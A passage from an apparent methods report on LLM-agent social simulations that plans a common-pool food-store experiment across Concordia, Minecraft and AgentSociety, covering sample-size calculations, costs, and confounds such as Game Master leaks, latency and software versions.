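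Yang also divided agents into two communities with opposing opinions. Without special instructions, the gap between them shrank to between 38 and 55 per cent of its original size. It persisted only when the prompts gave agents a confirmation bias. None of the five main models moved away from an opposing neighbour's opinion. This fits AgentSociety's gun-control experiment, in which no agent came to hold its original view more strongly after receiving opposing messages. AgentSociety's result may reflect how language models respond to arguments, so platforms should not rely on opposing messages to reduce polarisation among people.

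A test of one agent with one neighbour can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded most strongly to a single neighbour's numerical opinion, but groups of six DeepSeek agents that discussed an issue in ordinary language remained divided. Claude and GPT responded least to a single neighbour, yet their groups almost reached agreement. This is some of the best evidence that collective behaviour can differ from what individual tests suggest, and it came from groups of only six agents. Across 16 models, an agent's response to a whole group predicted the group's outcome much better than its response to one neighbour did, though not perfectly.

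Most of Yang's groups had six to ten agents, so it is unclear whether the same patterns hold for a thousand. The method works at any size, but it requires several runs with different starting opinions. For Project Sid, researchers could also have the priests preach a religion with a new, meaningless name. An agent that had never heard a priest or convert would then have almost no reason to mention it, whereas an agent running on any recent language model could mention the Spaghetti Monster because of the model's training data.

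*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) raises similar doubts. Yang describes it as a critique that uses a checklist to argue that much of the reported collective behaviour is an artefact. AgentSociety is among the studies it covers. A checklist can identify a badly designed experiment, while Yang's test measures how much of a particular result came from the model.

### What Concordia would need

Concordia would have to support ten times as many agents to match AgentSociety's hurricane experiment. Most of that increase would come from moving the Game Master's routine rulings and message delivery into code, as described earlier. Concordia would also need something like AgentSociety's agent groups and a reliable way to retry failed model calls. Otherwise, an overloaded model server could leave some agents unable to respond without the researcher noticing.

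Suppose 1,000 agents each make four model calls per round, each call takes five seconds, and the server handles 100 at once. A round then takes 200 seconds, and a simulated day of 48 rounds takes about 2.7 hours. Ten one-day runs with a propagandist and ten without would take a little over two days, which is manageable. But each run produces 48,000 actions, and a person reading them at ten seconds each would need 133 hours. A language model would therefore have to search the transcripts for harm, with people checking a sample.

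*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* uses a few hundred to a few thousand language-model calls to fit a simple mathematical model of how an agent decides, then simulates a society of any size on a laptop. In tests on eight existing simulations, including one of an economy, the method's accuracy depended mainly on what each agent perceives and remembers. It would probably work well for Concordia agents that see only how much food is left. Agents that gossip in ordinary language would be much harder to replace, because the simple model would have to capture how they respond to whatever their neighbours might say.

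## One harm experiment planned in all three frameworks

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether agents that each behave reasonably ruin a shared food supply more often when they can talk privately. The agents might persuade each other to take less food, or they might spread rumours of a shortage until most of them hoard. The experiment can run in Concordia with 12 agents, in Minecraft with 25, and in AgentSociety with 1,000 or 30,000. Each version needs different code and can go wrong in a different way.

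### The store and the two conditions

The store works as before, with ten portions per agent and regrowth of a fifth each round. Each agent sees the stock at the start of the round and takes one or two portions, but it gets no report of what the others take. In private runs, an agent may send one message per round, which only the recipient can read. In silent runs, agents can't send messages. A run counts as a collapse if the store is empty before the end.

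To check that the agents are reasonable, the researcher first gives each one its own store of ten portions. An agent that always takes two empties the store in the tenth round, so to make it last, an agent has to take less in about a third of the rounds. If agents that pass this test together ruin the large store, poor foresight is an unlikely explanation.

Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that language models are trained on a lot of text about games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, which affects how the models play these games. One remedy is to disguise the game with a different story. The store could be a fishery in some runs and a shared computing budget in others, with each story used equally often in both conditions.

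| | Agents | Full store | Hoarders needed to ruin it | Rounds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia | 12 | 120 | 9 | 50 |
| Minecraft | 25 | 250 | 17 | 40 (30 seconds each) |
| AgentSociety | 1,000 | 10,000 | 667 | 48 (half a simulated hour each) |
| AgentSociety | 30,000 | 300,000 | Just over 20,000 | 48 (half a simulated hour each) |

Collapse rates from different rows are not comparable, even if the agents are identical. Suppose each agent decides once whether to hoard, and has a 60 per cent chance of choosing to take a second portion throughout the run. The store then collapses in 23 per cent of runs with 12 agents and 27 per cent with 25, but almost never with 1,000, because the share of hoarders in a large population stays close to 60 per cent, which is too low to cause a collapse. The researcher should therefore compare private with silent runs only within one framework and at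 one population size.

### Why the experiment needs 78 runs

All the agents in a run depend on the same store, so they go hungry together. Suppose a researcher does one private run with 1,000 agents, in which the store collapses, and one silent run, in which it does not. If the store collapses 35 per cent of the time in either condition, chance alone produces this result in 23 per cent of such pairs (0.35 × 0.65), even though a count of 1,000 hungry agents against none looks overwhelming.

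A standard formula shows how little the extra agents add:

effective number of observations = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of agents in a run and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two agents. If all agents always have the same outcome, ρ is 1 and the run counts as one observation. Even when ρ is 0.5, 1,000 agents count as only about two independent observations.

The number of runs depends on how large a difference the researcher wants to detect. Suppose the store collapses in 20 per cent of silent runs and 50 per cent of private ones. The researcher accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists, and wants an 80 per cent chance (the "power") of detecting a real one. The number of runs per condition is

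n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two collapse rates, p̄ is their average, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power. With rates of 0.2 and 0.5, n comes to 38.4, so the experiment needs 39 runs per condition, or 78 in all. A stricter exact test would need about 45 per condition. To tell 20 per cent from 35 per cent, the researcher would need 138.

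With four runs per condition, as in Altera's tax experiment, a difference would be statistically significant only if all four runs collapsed in one condition and none did in the other. If the true collapse rates were 20 and 50 per cent, that would happen about 3 per cent of the time.

### Twelve agents in Concordia

The researcher has to write one component that tracks the stock, prompts each agent for a number and calculates the regrowth, and another that delivers messages. The experiment also needs twelve characters and a script that repeats the run.

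Concordia logs the agents' actions and observations, and the form-based builder from United Nations University (UNU) exports them as a table with one row per agent and step. The builder can also export the history of a variable such as the stock, but a language model reconstructs that history from the finished log, so the numbers may be wrong even though they look like measurements. The store component should therefore save the stock to a file every round.

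Researchers have to infer what the agents meant from the text of their messages. The private runs can produce 23,400 messages, which a language model could sort into warnings, promises and proposals to hoard. People should check a sample of the sorted messages without knowing which runs collapsed.

With three components for each agent and three for the Game Master, the formula given earlier yields 240 calls per round. A run of 50 rounds takes 12,000 calls, and 78 runs take 936,000. Made one at a time at five seconds each, these calls would take 54 days. UNU's builder accepts up to 50 runs per batch but runs them one after another, so the researcher would want to run several copies of the program at once.

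The main risk is that the Game Master will leak private messages, because its model reads them when it describes what happens. Suppose eight of the twelve agents hoard, a level the store can withstand indefinitely. Alice privately tells Bob that she is hiding food, and the Game Master then tells Carla that Alice looks nervous and is carrying a full bag. Carla becomes the ninth hoarder, and the store runs out 16 rounds later. A silent run has no such secrets to leak, so the researcher would attribute the shortage to the agents' private talk instead of the Game Master's leak.

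Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026) lists a new switch in Concordia 2.4.0 that turns off model-written observations to prevent information from leaking. It should also eliminate 144 of the 240 calls per round. But the Game Master's model would still write the event statements, so the experiment needs a further control.

One way to test whether the Game Master caused the result is to repeat the experiment with a different model in that role. Concordia's generic simulation has had a setting for this since version 2.3.0. A stronger control puts all the Game Master's rules into code that records the amounts, delivers the messages and reports the stock, leaving only the agents' 48 calls per round. If private talk no longer makes a difference, the original result probably came from the Game Master.

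### Twenty-five agents in Minecraft

The researcher first has to rebuild the agents from the description in *Project Sid*. The store needs a server plug-in that opens a chest of bread for 20 seconds in every 30. A chest can hold only whole loaves, so the plug-in has to track the exact stock and round down when it refills the chest. The agents also need a private channel, because nearby agents can overhear ordinary speech in Project Sid.

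The server tracks what each agent carries, and the plug-in can log every withdrawal. The agents' intentions are harder to establish because, as in Altera's experiments, a language model would have to infer them from text, here from goals and messages. Saving each controller's decisions would reduce the guesswork.

Seventy-eight 20-minute runs take 26 server-hours of real time. Goal-setting alone would take 234,000 to 468,000 model calls at the pace Altera reported. The researcher can save time only by running several worlds in parallel. Thirteen worlds at once would finish all the runs in two hours, but their 325 agents might compete for the same hardware and model server.

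Delay can produce a false result, because agents that talk make more model calls and may respond more slowly. Suppose 18 of the 25 agents want a second portion. The 25 agents then take 43 portions a round, and the store runs out in about the twentieth round. If delays in the private runs make agents miss one visit in ten, they take about 39 portions a round, which the store can replace. The researcher would conclude that private talk protects the store, although the store lasted only because agents were late.

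The software should therefore log every agent's response time and the server's speed. Equal numbers of private and silent runs should also take place at the same time, so that a busy model server affects both.

The researcher should then repeat the experiment with isolated agents. The spacing from Altera's individual tests works here too if each agent has its own chest with ten loaves. Half of the agents can receive prewritten messages at the usual rate, so that they do the extra work of talking without a real partner. If they miss more visits than the rest, this work is slowing them down.

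Running the agents in isolation also repeats the test of reasonable behaviour under Minecraft's conditions. An agent that passed the test in a simple text exercise may always take two loaves to be safe in Minecraft, because walking to the chest is so slow. A village of such agents would ruin the store without influencing each other, and a researcher who skipped this control could mistake that for a collective harm. Because isolated agents can't affect one another, each counts as a separate observation, and one 20-minute run provides 25 observations.

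### A thousand or thirty thousand agents in AgentSociety

The store is easiest to build in AgentSociety 2, where the researcher writes it as an environment module. AgentSociety 2 requires such a module to have a set of tools that agents can call and a function that runs at every step. The tools would let an agent read the stock, claim one or two portions and send a message. The step function would share out the food and calculate the regrowth.

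AgentSociety's *Storage and Result Access* explains that a module can declare which values it will save at every step. The researcher should declare the stock and each agent's portions, and the step function has to write them. The software logs each agent's tool calls automatically. The agents' memories are a poor substitute for these records because, according to AgentSociety's *Using Agents*, an agent doesn't save a memory at every step. The researcher again has to infer motives from the messages, and the private runs with 1,000 agents can produce 1.9 million of them.

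Seventy-eight one-day runs would take about 2,000 GPU-hours with 1,000 agents and 38,000 with 30,000 agents, based on the GPU time per agent calculated earlier from Zhang and colleagues' speed test. On the 24 GPUs used in that test, the runs would take about three and a half days with 1,000 agents and 65 days with 30,000.

These figures come from the older city simulator, in which agents made about 288 calls a day. An AgentSociety 2 agent chooses one tool per model call. Reading the stock, claiming food and ending the step take three calls, and the router makes at least one more for each of the two requests. That makes at least five calls per step, or 240 a day, and sending a message every step raises the total to 336. The number of calls is similar, but the prompts are probably longer, so the GPU-hours are best treated as a minimum.

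Large populations may need fewer runs, because if the agents decide largely independently, nearly all runs in a condition will end the same way. Five collapses in five private runs and none in five silent ones would be significant at the 1 per cent level. Ten runs with 30,000 agents take about 4,800 GPU-hours. The researcher has to choose the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as a result looks significant makes false findings more likely.

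A particular risk with AgentSociety is that its agents may hoard because their design gives them human needs. Suppose 60 per cent of 1,000 agents take a second portion in the silent runs. They use 1,600 portions a round, which the store can replace. In the private runs, messages about a possible shortage make safety the most pressing need for many agents. The share taking a second portion rises to 70 per cent, and the store runs out in round 22. Agents without simulated needs might have read the same messages and behaved no differently, so the result would be weak evidence about AI systems in general.

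The control repeats both conditions without the needs module. AgentSociety 2 models needs in a skill called daily-guidance, a package of instructions and scripts that has an agent plan its day. AgentSociety's *Agent Skills* explains that the agent's language model picks skills from a list of short descriptions. The description of daily-guidance marks it as mandatory for everyday behaviour in steps of an hour or less.

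An agent may load the skill even if the researcher leaves it out of the initial settings, so the researcher also has to hide it from the list and then check the tool logs.

### The bill, with and without controls

The table uses the example prices and call lengths from the earlier cost calculation. AgentSociety's dollar figure is what a provider would charge for the calls; a researcher with GPUs would pay for GPU-hours instead.

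| 78 runs | Model calls | Example cost | Time or computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia, 12 agents | 936,000 | $560 | 54 days with no parallel computation |
| Minecraft, 25 agents | 234,000–468,000 for goals alone | At least $140–$280 | 26 server-hours |
| AgentSociety, 1,000 agents | 22 million | $13,000 | 2,000 GPU-hours |
| AgentSociety, 30,000 agents | 670 million | $400,000 | 38,000 GPU-hours |

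Controls can require more runs than the original experiment. Suppose private talk makes a statistically significant difference with the original Game Master but not with the coded one. That alone doesn't show that the original Game Master caused the difference, because an experiment with 80 per cent power fails to detect a real effect one time in five.

The researcher has to test whether the effect of private talk differs between the two Game Masters. If the effect is 30 percentage points with one and zero with the other, the test needs about 64 runs for each combination of condition and Game Master, or 256 in all. In Concordia, these runs would use about 1.8 million calls and cost $1,100 at the example price. The equivalent test of the needs module would take about 6,500 GPU-hours with 1,000 agents and 124,000 with 30,000, so it makes sense to run it with 1,000.

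### Set-up work and exact versions

UNU counted 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python in Concordia's standard examples, 1,600 in those with custom Game Masters and payoff rules, and more than 7,000 in research scenarios with large sets of characters. The store experiment is closest to the 1,600-line examples. UNU uses these figures to argue for its own builder, so they may be too high. The builder's ready-made fishery would make a good starting point, but the researcher would still have to write the code that tracks the stock and delivers private messages.

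AgentSociety 2 probably needs less code. A complete three-agent example in AgentSociety's *Quick Start* has fewer than 50 lines, though it uses a ready-made environment and only asks the agents to introduce themselves. Running the experiment in Minecraft takes by far the most work, because the researcher has to rebuild the agents too.

The researcher also has to settle on the exact version of the software before the first run. United Nations University did this by publishing the copy of Concordia 2.4.0 that had produced its results, which includes two small changes to the Game Master, and its builder installs that copy automatically (*The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source*, 2026). Anyone who installed the standard version 2.4.0 instead would be using a slightly different Game Master.

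Even a changed default can reverse the outcome. In version 2.2.0, Google DeepMind raised Concordia's default temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, from 0.5 to 1.0. Suppose a model that must answer with the single word "one" or "two" chooses "two" 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.5, each answer's probability is proportional to the square of its probability at 1.0, so the model chooses "two" 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent, of the time. Twelve agents would then take an average of 20.3 portions a round instead of 19.2. The store can replace 20 portions a round, so it would tend to last with the new default and run out with the old one.

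A bug that Google DeepMind fixed in Concordia 2.3.0 could have made private talk appear to affect collapse rates even if it did not. When an agent repeated an action in identical words, Concordia could discard the repetition, leaving the Game Master with outdated information. This would have happened mainly in silent runs, where "Alice takes two portions" may recur word for word in every round, because in private runs a new message usually accompanies the action and changes the text.

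AgentSociety 2 changes quickly as well. Its documentation now covers version 2.8.3, up from 2.1.5 in June. Developers have removed the built-in skills for observation, cognition, planning and memory, so the same experiment may now test agents that work differently. For Minecraft, the researcher should archive the rebuilt agents, the plug-in and the server version.

All three experiments also need a dated version of the language model, because a provider can update a model without changing its name. If the researcher did all the silent runs first and the provider updated the model before the runs with private talk, any resulting change in behavior would look like an effect of private talk. Alternating the two conditions protects against this confusion, and using an archived open model prevents such updates.
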